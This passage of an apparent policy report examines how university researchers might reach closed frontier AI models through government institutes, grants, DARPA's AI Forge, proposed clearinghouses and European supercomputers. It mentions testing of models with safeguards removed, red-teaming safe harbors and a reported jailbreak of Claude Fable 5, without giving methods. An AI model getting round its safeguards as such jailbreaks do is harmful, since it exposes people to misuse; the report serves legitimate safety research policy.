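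Official announcements can blur the difference between access for governments and access for outside researchers. In 2023, according to The Decoder's *UK government gains access to OpenAI and DeepMind's AI models*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would open their models to the British government "for research and security purposes". The companies had promised the government access, though a university researcher might have thought the promise covered outside researchers too.

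### What the institutes receive

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI in May 2026.

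NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI test models before and after their release and do other research on them. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that CAISI can measure what a model could do if misused. The team with the detector for false statements asks for something very similar in request (a), which NAIRR's credits can't buy.

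Access extends beyond CAISI, but only to other parts of the government. Evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. NIST's announcement doesn't mention contractors, grant holders or academics. It is only a summary, so the agreements might still allow for them, but it describes no program that a university team could apply to.

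For one set of tests, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute "in-depth model access", including tools they don't release and details of their safeguards, according to the institute. That helps testers look for ways around the safeguards, but it doesn't necessarily let them see inside the model. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* (around July 2025) said the institute's tests had suffered from a lack of direct access to internals such as weights. The institute's access may have deepened since then. If it hasn't, the institute couldn't help the detector team with request (b), because it couldn't read the activations either.

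Google DeepMind made two agreements with Britain in December 2025, and one of them does offer access to outside researchers. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, the company promises British scientists priority access to its AI tools for science, such as AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. The memorandum isn't legally binding, according to Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation*, but it shows that a government can negotiate on behalf of outside researchers. However, access to tools for studying genomes and weather doesn't help the detector team, which wants to study the model itself.

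The other agreement is between the company and the institute. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated collaboration between the two teams. They will study how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and how AI affects the economy. Google DeepMind (2025) also lists the social and emotional effects of AI on its users as a research topic. An academic who wanted to join would presumably need an invitation from the company or the institute.

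### Thirty days before the trusted partners

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models. It works in three steps:

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark for a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*.
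2. The developer of a covered model gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

Legal summaries differ on when the 30 days end. Mondaq places them before public release, while Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* places them before release to the trusted partners. Taft's reading seems more precise. It means the government sees a model before the partners do, and the partners see it before everyone else.

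The 30 days include 20 to 22 working days, about the same as the 20 in the European Union's code of practice. A draft of the order had given the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. That would have been about 64 working days, perhaps enough for a short outside study.

In the third step, the government vets outsiders, as the administration did that month with GPT-5.6 Sol's customers. But the order is about defence against cyberattacks, and the partners that Mondaq describes operate critical infrastructure. Access is meant to let them strengthen their systems before attackers get the same model. A university team might get onto the list with a project on software vulnerabilities, but it would have a harder time with one on whether a model knows that it is stating a falsehood.

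An agency would also struggle to include academics during its own 30 days of access. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes the conditions on the government's access, which cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. An agency that shared a model with a university would probably have to impose the same terms. The insider-risk condition is a reason to admit as few people as possible, and the nondisclosure condition could prevent researchers from publishing anything.

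Developers can also decline to take part. The order states explicitly that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, advised developers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks before a 60-day window closed. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, suggests that the scheme could become the foundation for more substantial federal oversight. If it does, the rules could include provisions for researchers, but the current order gives officials little reason to add them.

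### British grants and what they pay for

The UK AI Security Institute also funds outside researchers, and its *Grants* page describes two of the programmes. Systemic Safety Grants, the institute's first grant programme, support 20 projects on how society can withstand failures and misuse of AI. The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad. The institute decides case by case whether the fund will also provide computing. The page doesn't mention access to models for either programme.

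The third and largest is the Alignment Project, which funds work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the project started in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies, and new partners later raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round funded more than 60 projects, so the average grant was about £450,000. The detector team's project seems to fit, and a grant could pay the team's salaries.

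Model access was a late and modest addition to the institute's grants. UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, written for the 2025 round, lists cash, computing credits and help from experts. The computing credits came from Amazon Web Services, which pledged up to £5 million, according to the UK government. The project's current page, UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, says the project "can offer" API credits too. This is the clearest case of an institute grant that includes model access, though the page doesn't list how many projects received API credits or which models they used.

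Further down, the same page advertises jobs at the institute that come with "priority access to top models". Staff get models on terms that the institute has negotiated with developers, but the institute does not pass this access on to outside researchers. Their API credits pay for what any customer can buy, with refusals in place.

A grant holder may still benefit indirectly from the staff's access. The Challenge Fund tells applicants that their research could feed into the institute's tests of real models, and each shortlisted applicant works with a research sponsor from the institute. A team could therefore design an experiment for the staff to run. Shevlane proposed much the same arrangement with developers. The detector team could send the institute its statements and receive the share that the model answered falsely. But the institute's agreement with the developer would have to allow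 it to report the results to the team, and the fund's promise that research "could be applied" to testing does not give a team the right to have its experiment run.

The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project both have published timetables of eight to ten weeks from application to decision, slightly less than the three months that NAIRR applicants may have to wait. Each funder of the Alignment Project may score proposals by its own criteria, and Anthropic and Amazon were among the funders from the start. The Alignment Project has closed to applications, and the institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

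### AI Forge

AI Forge, an American programme, comes closest to making a government body a broker of models. DARPA, the US military's research agency, developed it with NSF and in close collaboration with CAISI. Its applicant guide, DARPA's *AI Forge*, promises university researchers "access to frontier-scale compute and models" for work on 15 national security challenges. The challenges cover interpretability, control (getting AI systems to reliably carry out human intent) and robustness against attack.

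In June 2026, DARPA asked universities about their interest and received nearly 130 responses. Each participating university can submit one proposal per round, on one challenge, in no more than five pages. Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the process. A governing council invites some teams to a Pitch Day and chooses the winners, and Riverside Research then gives each winning university a 12-month subcontract.

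GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website that handles the applications, explains how teams will get their models. The first round uses cloud services instead of self-hosted models, and each proposal has to estimate the computing or model credits it needs. The terms are generous in that these costs don't count towards the project's main budget. But credits suggest the same kind of access that NAIRR gives, and neither document promises deeper access to closed models.

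One challenge is to trace an AI system's failure back through a long series of interactions "without access to model internals", for which an ordinary API would be enough. Another is to find which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, which a team can't do without reading and altering activations. The detector team could work on the second challenge with an open-weight model and rented machines. To use a closed model, the team would need a developer to provide more access than its usual API does, and the website's list of participants includes 13 government sponsors but no AI company. Eight companies attended the January 2026 workshop that helped to choose the challenges, but DARPA doesn't name them.

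AI Forge is also much more selective than the Alignment Project about who takes part:

| | Alignment Project | AI Forge, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Largest usual award | £1 million | $1.5 million |
| Who may apply | Universities, non-profits and companies, in Britain or abroad | US universities and military academies |
| Who may lead | No nationality rule in the guidance | US citizens and permanent residents |
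| Model access | API credits for some projects | Model credits, estimated in the proposal |
| Projects | More than 60 funded | None active in late August 2026 |

Other foreign researchers can join an AI Forge team, but they need approval before the pitch stage, and even permanent residents must complete extra forms and upload two identity documents. Each university is limited to one proposal, so teams may first have to win an internal contest. If all 129 participating universities applied in both of the year's expected rounds, they would submit 258 proposals. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), its notice inviting universities to respond, DARPA anticipated "several" awards a year.

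National laboratories can't take part in AI Forge at all. This excludes Los Alamos, one of the few public bodies known to hold a closed model's weights. Los Alamos might have been able to run deeper experiments for the universities.

As of late August, AI Forge had produced no results. The first round had closed and the date of the next had not been announced, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. The programme will test whether a government can pass on access to models once its first teams find out which models their credits can buy.

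### Joining, testing and borrowing tools

Some researchers could get access by working inside an institute. A university researcher on secondment (a temporary posting to another employer) might be able to use the institute's models as its staff do. The researcher would work under the institute's rules, and would probably have to work on its questions and ask permission before publishing. The UK institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, but they joined as employees. AI Forge hopes for an exchange of talent between universities, companies and government, but the process on its website is for university projects and doesn't include placements.

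An institute could also hire an outside organisation to carry out some of its tests. The contractor would have access to the model for as long as it took to answer the institute's questions. Such a contract would normally leave less room for the contractor's own research than AI Forge's subcontracts, which are for research that the universities propose themselves within DARPA's challenges. The detector team might learn something useful about a model this way, but it couldn't count on being allowed to try out its probe.

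Joint exercises have so far mostly involved institutes and developers. The British institute worked with CAISI on its tests of safeguards, and with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others on monitoring models' reasoning. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes an agreement for Britain to share information and testing practice with Australia's new institute. This could save the Australian institute a lot of work, but it would still need access to models to test.

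Institutes can share tools most easily because they don't need a developer's consent to do so. One example is the UK institute's vllm-lens, a tool for reading activations that Pour Demain used in its enclave tests. It would save the detector team some programming, but for now it mainly helps people who study open-weight models.

### Whether an institute would make a good broker

An institute has already persuaded developers to hand over models with the safeguards off, which is the step a university would find hardest. It has standing agreements, staff whom developers know and, in CAISI's case, somewhere to work on classified material. Governments can also run more thorough security checks on applicants than any university could. A developer that wouldn't send such a model to a student laboratory might let one named researcher with a clearance use it at the institute.

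This route depends largely on whether developers would trust an institute's guests as they trust the institute. They presumably trust the institute partly because few people have access. Each additional person adds some risk of a leak, and because the agreements are voluntary, a developer could respond to a leak by cutting off the institute. An institute that admitted outside researchers would therefore be risking its own testing for the sake of someone else's paper. Institutes understandably give outsiders money and API credits but keep the sensitive models to themselves. To give outsiders access to those models, they would probably need an explicit instruction from their governments and a share of the credit for the results.

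Government institutes must for now ask developers for access, as any other intermediary would, which weakens the argument for them based on legal authority. The US order disclaims any power to license models, and Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind isn't binding. City AM warned that the British government therefore risked overstating its access. Parliament or Congress could give an institute legal powers, a prospect no university or charity has. But government ties can also reduce access, and Britain's institute may lose access to new models if the White House did ask companies to withhold them from it.

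Secrecy is a bigger problem for academics than for an institute's own staff, since a researcher who can't publish has little to show for the work. AI Forge partly addresses this. Its projects must count as fundamental research, which can normally be published, and it asks teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences. The British institute's agreement with Google DeepMind also provides for joint publications. But AI Forge promises credits, while more sensitive access goes to government evaluators, some of whom work in classified settings. An institute that wanted to give academics this more sensitive access would have to agree in advance on what they could publish. Both sides might accept a right to publish after a set delay, once the developer had fixed any dangerous flaw.

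Critics can also object that the state chooses the questions. AI companies and more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on AI Forge's challenges at the January workshop. DARPA argues that these problems need public money because they don't bring returns quickly enough for companies to focus on them. That's a good reason to fund them, and every funder has priorities. Anthropic, for example, reserved its NAIRR pledge for climate projects. Government institutes can also look beyond national security, and the British one studies AI's effects on jobs and on people's emotions. The objection is stronger for access than for funding. A team that is refused a grant can look for another, but if only government institutes have models with the safeguards off, a team whose question doesn't interest any of them can't study it on those models.

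## Proposals for national and international clearinghouses

A clearinghouse would be a single body that receives and vets requests to study several developers' models. It would give research teams somewhere to apply when no government institute is interested in their question. Of an intermediary's five functions, it would mainly perform vetting, and it could take on some of the accountability. It would not need to own computers or hold model weights.

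Clearinghouses for closed models are still mostly proposals. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes access decisions as ad hoc and finds no shared international standard for granting access. The paper was written in May 2026 for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

### From application to withdrawal

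No single proposal covers the whole procedure, but between them they supply most of the parts.

A team with a detector for false statements would start by filling in one form. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) suggests that the form could include the investigators' names, proof of their affiliation, the account they will use, their research focus and timeline, and any sensitive topics that would normally break the developer's rules. Declaring these topics would protect the team, because an automated monitor could flag thousands of prompts designed to draw out falsehoods as abuse.

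The clearinghouse would then verify applicants' identities and check that their university knows about the project. Hurel and colleagues also recommend screening the people involved and assessing the evaluator's security before access begins.

Deciding who counts as a researcher is difficult. Harrington and Vermeulen note in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) that EU law defines researchers by their affiliation to a university, research institute or similar body, which can exclude people whose organisations also campaign. This test would probably also exclude an artist mentioned by Longpre and colleagues. The artist found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended their account without warning.

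Reviewers would have to judge whether the experiment makes sense and what could go wrong with it. NAIRR's reviewers consider the science but not misuse. Shevlane compares the problem to that of laboratories that make DNA to order, which have to screen orders in case someone wants to make a weapon. A clearinghouse would also have to examine each request, even from a team it trusts. The main worry would be misuse with request (a) and theft of the model with request (b).

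A clearinghouse would approve a request at a particular level of access. Hurel and colleagues use the three levels from Charnock and colleagues but are clearer about where activations fit. They place partial reading of selected activations at AL2 and full access to internal states at AL3. Full write access, which presumably includes altering activations, is also at AL3. A clearinghouse could therefore grant request (b) in two stages. The team could read one layer while it trains the probe, and alter activations only once the probe works.

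Hurel and colleagues rate write access to a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because an attacker could tamper directly with the model's behaviour. The risk would be much smaller in a system like NDIF's, which discards a user's edits after each request.

Someone also has to monitor the work. Longpre and colleagues propose letting developers trace misuse through API keys to the organisation that approved the user. A clearinghouse could also compare a team's activity across developers, which no single company can do. But it couldn't hide the team's test statements from a developer that runs its own model, so the team would still need an enclave or a neutral host.

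A research team that the clearinghouse refused or suspended would need a way to appeal. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process for users at only three of seven developers (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney). Longpre and colleagues propose that appeals have written criteria, a time limit of, for example, 30 days, and ideally an independent reviewer.

Access would end on a fixed date. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, since forgotten accounts are a danger at every level of access. Under the rules Longpre and colleagues suggest, the team would still have to report any vulnerability promptly and may have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. For a serious breach, the clearinghouse could end a team's access to every developer's models at once.

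### Who would decide, and what would bind developers

Of these proposals, Shevlane's central repository would take over the most responsibilities from developers. He calls it "GitHub for structured access", after the website where programmers share code. It would host many developers' models, and a body with expert staff would decide how people could use each one and monitor whether they kept to the terms. He intended it mainly for academic laboratories and companies that can't afford to build their own controlled interface.

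This proposal would not oblige developers to join. Shevlane treats legal backing as a separate option, in which governments set standards for access and could require developers to let outsiders run interpretability tests. That requirement would help the detector team more than the repository would, because request (b) is an interpretability test and the largest developers already have their own interfaces.

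Longpre and colleagues propose that developers keep hosting their models but share the right to approve users with other institutions. They argue that researchers who look for flaws in a public model often have to break its terms of service, and so risk losing their accounts or being sued. They want developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who do this in good faith. Developers would need a way to tell these researchers from malicious users, so trusted universities, public agencies and non-profits would authorise researchers in advance. As a precedent, they cite the University of Michigan's role as intermediary in Meta's election studies.

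One proposal is a pilot through NAIRR, which could help assemble the approving organisations, including foreign universities and non-profits such as EleutherAI and MLCommons. Each organisation would choose its own researchers and answer for any misuse through its API keys. That responsibility would give it a good reason to check people carefully, but also a reason to turn away anyone whose work looks risky.

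The developer would be bound only by its own promise and would keep some control over access. Longpre and colleagues concede that the scheme would be severely limited if developers accepted very few partners or excluded their critics. Still, public pressure can have some effect. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal.

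For developers that won't share the decision, the proposal includes an alternative that requires less review. Researchers register their plans, and the developer looks at a plan only if its systems flag the account. If the flagged violations match the registered topics and the researcher has followed the disclosure rules, the account may qualify for an exemption. A developer that still has concerns can suspend the account and contact the researcher's institution, and the researcher can appeal.

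Both versions cover models that are already public, and neither provides activations. Longpre and colleagues call their protections a precondition for wider participation in deeper access, if developers offer it. They also cite a 2022 proposal from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models for a board to review requests for deeper access. Such a board is closer to what request (b) needs.

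In a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen found that the six developers they examined act as gatekeepers and can favour research that is less of a commercial threat. Seven of their eight recommendations are for the industry, and the eighth is that policymakers create an independently mediated programme of structured access for researchers. They expect the more ambitious changes to need policy intervention, which would probably mean a law that binds the developers.

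The EU already has such a law for social media and other very large online platforms. Article 40(4) of its Digital Services Act lets researchers request platform data to study systemic risks, as Harrington and Vermeulen describe. Two campaigning research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, used it to ask Microsoft for data, including data on public use of Copilot, an assistant then built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Such data could show how people use a model, but not what happens inside it, which is what the detector team wants to know.

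Hurel and colleagues propose a security framework rather than a clearinghouse. Drawing on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, they list seven security risks, rate them for each type of access and recommend controls. The framework covers access to closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not by regulators. The developer alone is responsible for 8 of the 21 groups of controls and shares responsibility for the other 13 with the evaluator. No independent body makes decisions, and developers are not obliged to grant access. When they do, a contract sets the terms.

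Harrington, Vermeulen and one of Longpre's co-authors were on the taskforce, so its members probably knew about independent mediation. Google supported the project, and leaving the decision with each developer suits Google. But the group included both developers and evaluators, and it may have found it easier to agree on risks than on who should hold power. The framework would still be useful to a clearinghouse, since three companies can only act on one application if they agree on what its terms mean.

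| Proposal | Who decides | What binds the developer | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane's repository | The body that oversees it | Nothing, unless governments add legal backing | Users in general, including researchers |
| Longpre and colleagues' pre-review | Approved universities, agencies and non-profits | Its own public promise | Researchers and others who test public models |
| Harrington and Vermeulen's programme | An independent mediator | Probably a law | Public-interest researchers |
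| Hurel and colleagues' framework | The developer, by agreement with the outside party | A contract, once it grants access | Evaluators and independent researchers |

### Sending request (b) to three developers

If the detector team sent request (b) to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google separately today, it would probably get three refusals, if it got replies at all. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers without connections at a company may never hear back, though they base this on informal discussions among people who already did such work. A clearinghouse couldn't make an unwilling developer agree, so this example assumes that all three are willing in principle.

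| Step | Three separate requests | Through a clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Three forms | One form |
| Identity and institution checks | Three | One |
| Review of the science and its risks | Three | One, if the developers accept it |
| Contract | Three negotiations | One standard contract, with terms added for each model |
| Consent to open the model | Three | Three |
| Building and securing access to activations | Three | Three |
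| Adapting the experiment to the model | Three | Three |
| Monitoring for theft of the weights | Three | Three, plus a view across developers |
| Appeal | Wherever a developer offers one | One, though a developer might still refuse |

The remaining steps take the most work. Architectures differ, so the team has to choose new layers and train a new probe for each model. Each developer also has to set its own limit on activations, and it won't want to share the details behind that decision with a competitor.

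A simple calculation shows how much work this leaves. Let *a* be the hours spent on an application, *v* the hours spent vetting it and *d* the hours of work specific to one developer. For *n* developers, the totals are

separately: *n*(*a* + *v* + *d*)

through a clearinghouse: *a* + *v* + *nd*.

Suppose a team wants access to models from three developers, and the application takes 20 hours, vetting 15 and the work for each developer 100. Three separate requests take 405 hours. A clearinghouse that handles the application and vetting once reduces the total to 335, a saving of 17%. If the team only wanted ordinary API credits and each developer needed two hours to set them up, the totals would be 111 and 41 hours, a saving of 63%. A clearinghouse therefore saves the largest share of the work on shallow access, which researchers can already get most easily.

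A clearinghouse may not save any time. A team that wants access from three developers can send all three requests on the same day, so it waits only as long as the slowest developer takes. If each developer needs four weeks for vetting and eight to set up access, the team waits 12 weeks. With a clearinghouse that vets in four weeks, the wait would be the same. If the clearinghouse took 12 weeks, about as long as NAIRR may take to announce an award, the wait would be 20 weeks, or 24 if the developers then repeated the vetting.

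The larger benefit for the detector team might be a public record of how developers responded, which doesn't exist when three developers ignore three emails. If a clearinghouse had approved the project and published each developer's answer, anyone could see which companies had turned down a request that independent reviewers considered safe.

### One gate instead of three

Separate applications do have the advantage of giving a researcher several chances. Suppose that each of three developers would wrongly reject a sound but unusual project half the time, and that they decide independently. All three would reject it in

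(1/2)³ = 1/8

of cases. A single clearinghouse with equally poor judgement would shut it out half the time. Real developers don't decide independently, since none of them is likely to welcome research that would embarrass the whole industry, so three applications are worth less than this suggests. But one committee's taste could still decide what a whole field studies.

Harrington and Vermeulen warn against giving all external research to one outside organisation, such as an AI safety institute, because this would create bottlenecks and narrow the range of expertise. They were writing about who does the research, but a single body that approves everyone else's research could cause the same problems.

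One remedy is to have several approving organisations, as Longpre and colleagues propose. If a researcher could try three universities and each could approve the project for all developers, the chance of a wrongful rejection would fall back to one in eight, on the same assumptions. But a dishonest applicant would also get three chances, so the organisations would have to tell one another about refusals for safety reasons, without holding refusals on scientific grounds against applicants.

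Appeals would also help. If an independent reviewer corrected 60% of a single clearinghouse's mistaken rejections, the share of sound but unusual projects it shut out would fall from 50% to 20%. The clearinghouse could also limit its reviewers to judging risk and feasibility, and let researchers judge the importance of the question. Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise not to use possible harm to the company's interests as a reason to limit research. A clearinghouse could similarly promise not to reject projects for conflicting with its reviewers' opinions.

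Shevlane defends central control by arguing that releasing a model to everyone gives each person the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it. A body that sets the rules of access could give people that say, which he considers closer to the political meaning of democracy. This argument supports a clearinghouse only if the public has some real influence over its rules. A committee of professors from a few famous universities would control access without giving the public that influence.

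Deadlines could speed up review, and Longpre and colleagues want applicants to get a decision with reasons within a set period. But a committee can ignore a deadline if missing it has no consequence. If a request to query a public model passed its deadline, the clearinghouse could approve it automatically and check the project later if something looked wrong. Automatic approval would be reckless for requests to access activations or a model that refuses less often. Those requests would still need a full review, but reviewers would have more time for them if they stopped reading every request to query a public model.

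A clearinghouse also creates a security problem, because one stolen staff account could give an intruder access to several developers' models. Hurel and colleagues find that stolen credentials make other threats worse at every level of access. The clearinghouse could reduce this danger by approving researchers and leaving each developer to issue its own credentials. The developer could then stop a suspicious session without waiting for a committee. But it could also quietly refuse access to an approved researcher, so this safer design leaves developers with more of the power that a clearinghouse would ideally take away.

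### The AI Safety Project

Ho and colleagues propose an international AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and the fusion experiment ITER, that would recruit leading experts and give them computing power, engineers and access to developers' models. The argument for a joint effort is that safety research is a public good. Everyone benefits from it regardless of who pays, so each country and company tends to spend too little on it.

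The project's leaders would choose its staff and direct the research, and developers' only obligations would come from their agreements with the project. It would serve people who join it, so the detector team would have to join rather than just apply. Ho and colleagues expect the US and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to take the lead, and they eventually want broad membership so that the project's findings influence AI development around the world.

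The comparison with CERN is weak on one key point, because the AI Safety Project would borrow its most important equipment from companies that could take it back, while CERN has its own accelerators.

Ho and colleagues also worry that the project's researchers could copy the models, so they suggest restricting membership, compartmentalizing information, structuring access and reviewing work internally. These precautions conflict with the aim of broad membership, and compartmentalizing information would make it harder for the team's colleagues to check its results. The problem is worst for work like request (b), which Ho and colleagues expect to need the weights and architecture, while some evaluations need only an API.

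Ho and colleagues also worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies. Those researchers may do their best work close to the people who build the systems, and a company that lost them would have less safety expertise in-house. Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments or advisory roles. A dual appointment would keep the expertise in the company, but the researcher would then be studying an employer's product, which outside research should avoid. A clearinghouse for university researchers wouldn't draw staff away from the companies because nobody would have to change jobs.

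"International Institutions for Advanced AI" leaves open whether its proposed AI Safety Project would be the best way to make progress on safety. Another of the paper's four models, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would obtain AI systems for countries that can't build their own, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts. The Collaborative could spread access widely, but its main purpose is to help people use AI, and safety research would likely be a sideline.

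### The export restriction of June 2026

Any international scheme also depends on governments, which can restrict foreign access to models. On 12 June 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order covered foreign governments, companies and individuals, including foreign nationals working in the United States. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (2026) reports that even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access.

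The government acted after a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, reported a jailbreak. The partner said this way around Fable's safeguards unlocked Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders and experts urged the government to lift the ban, arguing that it could weaken the people who defend computer systems.

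Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In late June the government let it offer Mythos 5 to "trusted" American organisations (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The controls had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July.

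The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that Anthropic agreed to work with the authorities on security for future models and that the department kept the right to bring back licensing. It cites a letter from the commerce secretary that CNN and Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, don't mention, so these terms are less certain than the dates.

None of these reports mentions an outside research project that the restriction interrupted. Under its terms, a researcher in Toronto and a Canadian doctoral student in Boston would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to keep the models running for Americans. A year-long project could survive an 18-day gap, although nobody knew at the time that it would be so short. An evaluator with the 20 business days that count as adequate under the EU's code could have lost 12 of them.

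A national clearinghouse might have helped some researchers keep their access, because it would already have verified its users' identities and could have given Anthropic a list of Americans whose access could lawfully continue. But the same list would have shown exactly whom to cut off, and a mixed team would have had to carry on without its foreign members. Recording nationality makes it easier to exclude people on that basis, though a clearinghouse without those records may have to shut everyone out when access is restricted by nationality.

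The AI Safety Project would have done worse, because most of its staff would presumably have counted as foreign nationals under American rules, wherever the laboratory was. An exemption might have protected them, but WIRED reported, according to ASPI, that the administration didn't intend to exempt even its G7 allies, though G7 leaders discussed a framework for "trusted partners", particularly for cybersecurity. The restriction covered only Anthropic's two newest models, so the laboratory could have continued any work on older ones, which Ho and colleagues suggest using for some research.

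ASPI believes this was the first time Washington had applied export controls to the use of a leading model instead of to chips and computing. A single case can't show how often a government would do this, but a developer's agreement with an international clearinghouse would do little to protect researchers' access if the developer's own government ordered a suspension. The clearinghouse would need a separate agreement with that government, perhaps one that required advance notice or exempted researchers who had already passed the clearinghouse's checks.

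## Public AI research infrastructure outside the United States

Britain, the European Union, Switzerland and Germany all have public supercomputers on which researchers can run AI models, and some of the centres that operate them also keep models ready to use. Researchers would still have these machines if a government elsewhere cut off foreigners' access to a model.

For the team with the detector for false statements, these European centres can usually supply computing power and allow work on the internals of open-weight models. Some also host models. They usually cannot get the team access to closed models, though at least two German centres partly break this pattern by relaying access to them. Canada, India and Japan have their own public computing programmes, which may work differently.

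### Processor hours in Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) does much the same job as NAIRR. It offers time on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. The government's guidance page, *AI Research Resource*, lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia, all hardware companies, as AIRR's corporate partners. The list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which all made pledges to NAIRR.

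Academics can choose between a small and a large award, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The small one, the Gateway route, gives up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months. That is enough for the detector team, because four H100s can hold a model with 70 billion parameters, and running them nonstop for 90 days uses 4 × 24 × 90 = 8,640 GPU hours.

The large award gives between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours over 6 or 12 months. The 2026 round, described in *AI open access call* (2026), offered about 8 million GPU hours. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), an earlier call, reports that Isambard-AI has 5,444 GPUs, so the round equaled about 61 days of the whole machine's time. The round's priorities were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology, and did not include AI safety. The detector team could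 have presented its probe under AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and software tools, but it would have competed with projects that fit more naturally.

Applicants to this round reviewed up to five of one another's proposals each, and anyone who missed the reviewing deadline was disqualified. The scores sorted proposals into three tiers. The top tier received hours first and the middle tier got what was left, with a partial lottery where there wasn't enough for everyone. The lottery may help unusual research, although a proposal must still score well to enter the draw. The process was also quick, with the first projects able to start on 24 August, 38 days after applications closed on 17 July.

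An AIRR award on these machines provides only processor time. As with NAIRR's machines, that covers requests (b) and (c) for an open-weight model. The government's guidance, *AI Research Resource* (2026), added a "cloud access call" on 17 July. Cloud time can include closed models, as Microsoft's contribution to NAIRR does, but researchers then get the same access as any other customer.

The EU's counterpart is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which provides supercomputers across the continent. Its AI Factories, centres organised around these machines, help scientists and companies build and use AI. Scientists apply through EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which covers six months of computing. Applicants can come from universities, research institutes, public authorities or companies in the EU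 and associated countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*.

The call stays open all year, with six cut-off dates in 2026, and successful teams get access within a month of the cut-off. A team that just misses a cut-off would wait about three months in total, compared with almost four at NAIRR. Companies have their own, much faster routes. LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories* promises them a small trial allocation within two working days and a decision on up to 50,000 GPU hours within four.

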